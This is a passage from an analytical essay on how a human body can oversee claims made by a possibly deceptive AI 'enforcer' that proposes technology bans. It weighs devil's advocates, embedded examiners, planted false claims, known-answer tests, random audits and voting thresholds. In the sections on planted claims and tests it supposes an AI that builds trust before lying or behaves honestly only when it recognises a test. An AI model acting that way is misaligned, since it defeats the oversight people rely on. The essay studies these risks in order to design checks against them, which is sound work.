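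Challenges by special advocates have sometimes worked. In 2004 Britain's special immigration commission ruled in favour of M, a Libyan man detained as a suspected terrorist, after special advocates challenged the government's secret case against him. In 2006 an advocate who happened to be working on two cases noticed that the government's evidence about a false passport in one contradicted its evidence in the other. The advocate needed access to both files to spot this, but no special knowledge of intelligence work. A listing body could give many of the enforcer's secret claims to the same few advocates, so that they have a chance to notice contradictions.

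But special advocates have complained that in practice they can't call their own expert witnesses, which would severely limit them in a dispute about physics. An advocate who can't show an equation to a physicist can still look for contradictions, but a capable enforcer probably wouldn't leave many.

### An AI devil's advocate

An AI could also argue against each claim while members discuss it. It would cost much less than a barrister, and no member would have to risk unpopularity by doing so. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 120 small groups predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend.

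Each person made a prediction, saw one from an AI model and then discussed the case with the group. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained the model on data that left out Black defendants with few previous crimes, so its predictions for them were poor. In some groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 criticised either the model's prediction or the majority's view. The chatbot either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

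Only the chatbot that kept arguing against the model made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a chatbot, and the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.047, with four designs tested). None of the designs significantly reduced how often groups followed the model when it was wrong. The improvement came mainly from ordinary cases, not from the kind missing from the model's training data. This is discouraging for a listing body, because the hardest claims it would have to judge would be about technologies unlike any before them.

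The groups that decided most accurately also rated their own performance lowest, probably because constant argument is unpleasant. A listing body that chose its procedures by its members' ratings of them might drop the best one. GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, and some groups ignored it after it repeated itself. In the more recent debate experiments, a single good critique from a stronger model gave most of the benefit.

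An AI critic may at least make it easier for one member of a group to disagree with the rest. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members felt less isolated when an AI also objected, although its effect on decisions was subtle and some doubted it was worth the effort. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) let a dissenter send arguments privately to the AI, which presented them as its own. This anonymity often left people feeling less safe and less satisfied.

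A devil's advocate objects to every claim, so its objection alone is no evidence against a claim. Only the advocate's reasons can help, and members still have to judge those.

### Analysts, second advisers and resident examiners

A body with its own investigators depends less on the enforcer for evidence. The US Congress created such a staff, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and it produced about 750 reports.

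In 1984 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter of President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that the chance of a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the study withdrawn, but outside reviewers supported it and the office stood by it. Carter could judge the plan without knowing more about weapons than the whole Pentagon, because he had access to secret information and knew enough physics to see what the plan required.

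Congress closed the office in 1995, saving about $20 million a year. Critics had complained that its reports often arrived too late to affect a vote. The closure fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which someone with a good adviser has less reason to pay for their own investigation. A listing body's analysts would need funding that members couldn't easily cut.

AI advisers from other developers could do some of the same work faster. In the pension experiment, two leading AI models recommended substantially different portfolios from identical information. Everyone picked a portfolio before seeing just one of the recommendations, yet about 37 per cent of the difference between the two carried through to their final choices. A body that saw both recommendations would at least know that the matter was debatable. But advisers trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

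Outside examiners could also work inside the organisation that runs the enforcer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Such access would let examiners compare the enforcer's claims with its internal records, as Horowitz did with the FBI's. But even a narrow redaction can remove the evidence that matters most, and readers then have to trust the examiners' judgement about it. A listing body would have the same problem if it received only the public version of its examiners' report, so some of its members, or people they appoint, would have to read the full evidence. The examiners would also need a right of access that the organisation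 couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome report.

### Planting false claims and asking known questions

A body can find out how many false claims it accepts by having someone plant a few. Airports test their security staff in a similar way. Software adds images of guns and bombs to X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices, and undercover testers try to carry fake weapons through checkpoints. In 2015 American news organisations reported that such testers had got past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Ordinary records couldn't have shown this failure rate, because they leave out the weapons that screeners miss.

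Planting false claims may also keep people alert. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. If the enforcer were usually honest, false claims would be rare, and members would have a similar reason to stop looking.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors should get a break, a different task or more training. A body should also plant well-supported true claims, because if every planted claim were false, members could score perfectly by rejecting everything suspicious. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) points out that people can also rely on an AI too little, for example when a doctor rejects its accurate diagnosis.

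*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which planted errors revealed how much radiologists relied on advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. A deceptive enforcer could build trust in the same way for ten years before it lied.

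A few planted claims don't prove much, however. If a body caught all of 20 planted claims, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. Another serious danger is that members might mistake a real emergency for a drill. Someone outside the body would have to know which claims were planted and stop the enforcer from acting on them.

Planting false claims can show that reviewers are careless. Its biggest weakness is that people or weaker AIs would have to write the claims, so a body that caught them all might still miss every lie from the enforcer.

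The body could also test the enforcer by asking it questions whose answers the body already knows. For example, it could finish an experiment in secret and then ask the enforcer to predict the result. Wrong answers would count against the enforcer's competence or honesty, but right answers would count for less if the enforcer behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. If a model were just as suspicious in ordinary work, it couldn't use its suspicion to judge when lying was safe. The body therefore needs to know how often the enforcer suspects a test, both during tests and during ordinary work. An enforcer that can tell tests from ordinary work can be honest only when tested, so passing a test is very little evidence that it is honest the rest of the time.

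Random audits partly avoid this problem. The body would pick some real claims at random after the enforcer had made them, and check those much more thoroughly. If it audited 5 per cent of claims and the audits always exposed a lie, an enforcer would have a 5 per cent chance of getting caught if it lied once and a 64 per cent chance if it lied 20 times (1 − 0.95²⁰). Manheim and Homewood also note that audits work only if the auditors can identify what went wrong, so they can't help much with claims that only the enforcer understands.

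### Rules that require less knowledge

A body can limit the enforcer's power even over claims it can't judge. The following rules do this by setting what happens when members are unsure. They are compatible with most of the rubber-stamp argument, but not with its conclusion that the body's approval adds nothing. Under each rule, some hazards will be missed or dealt with late.

If no ban can start without the body's consent, the enforcer can't act on its word alone. But technologies stay legal while members deliberate. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 claims are true, that each review takes six months, and that a real hazard has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in each year that it is legal. The expected number of disasters during the reviews is

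950 × 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.48,

which means about a 38 per cent chance of at least one.

Temporary listings remove that risk, but they also make the other 50 technologies, which are harmless, illegal for six months. This is worthwhile if temporary bans end, but they don't always. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2025.

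Biologists had a better experience with restrictions on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They paused some experiments in 1974, but the strict rules that followed let laboratories keep producing evidence, and the rules became looser over the next few years as the laboratories worked safely. A temporary listing would need a similar exemption for contained research, or the body would learn nothing new during the ban.

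Expiry dates make members decide again. America's 1994 ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, and nobody had to prove it had failed. But each renewal also risks dropping a good ban. Suppose all 1,000 technologies start on the list and each comes up for renewal five times. The table uses two of the error rates from the earlier discussion of when a check is worth having.

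| How the body judges | False bans left, out of 50 | Real hazards dropped, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement (catches 60% of false claims, rejects 2% of true ones) | About 1 | 91 |
| Definite errors only (catches 20%, rejects 0.1%) | 16 | 5 |

A body that relies on its overall judgement would lift almost every false ban, but also nearly a tenth of the bans on real hazards. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the body's mistakes are independent each time it reviews a ban. If the enforcer tells a lie that members can't detect, they will probably renew the resulting ban every time.

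Requiring a supermajority makes it harder for false claims to pass. Suppose nine members judge independently, and each accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones.

| Votes needed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 25% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 9% |
| 8 of 9 | 44% | 2% |

With 950 true claims and 50 false ones, requiring six votes instead of five would prevent about 12 more false listings but leave about 63 more hazards unlisted. The change is worthwhile only if a false listing does at least five times as much harm as a missed hazard, which is unlikely if any of the hazards is a black ball. If most members follow the enforcer, a higher threshold won't stop its false claims.

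Finally, the body could have the right to remove any ban without the enforcer's agreement. Governments had no such option when coca came up in 2026, because WHO had recommended no change. A right to delist stops the enforcer from making its own mistakes permanent. But if members delist a real black ball, a month may be long enough for someone to publish the method, and relisting it would not undo that. The body could require a delay of, say, 90 days before a removal takes effect, with both sides' reasons published, as Australia requires when its government overrules the central bank. The delay would also keep a harmless technology illegal for three more months.

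### Skills that fade with disuse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", whereas many of these proposals assume that members keep the ability they start with. People who mostly approve a machine's work get less practice at doing it themselves, so they are least prepared when the machine makes a rare and serious mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

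*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites some evidence from medicine and aviation that people can lose skills when they rely on automation. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall. In a simulator study, airline pilots who usually flew with automation could still handle the aircraft by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and diagnosing failures, the kind of skills a listing body needs.

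Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to AI agents is harder than adapting to search engines was, because a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions that they have to follow as they happen. This time pressure is less of a problem for a listing body, which might have months for each claim. But the body might hear only a few claims a year, so it would get very little practice.

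One suggested remedy is for people to do the work regularly without AI. Members of the listing body could assess old hazard claims whose outcomes they don't know, then compare their answers with what happened. They could also rotate between the listing body and ordinary laboratories. Both would take time away from current claims, so some listings would come later. Practice on old chemicals and viruses would also do little to improve members' judgement of a technology unlike anything people have built.

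Fading skills could also make the enforcer's advice worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The system would then produce more of them, and reviewers would check even less. A listing body can avoid this by forbidding the use of its votes to train the enforcer.
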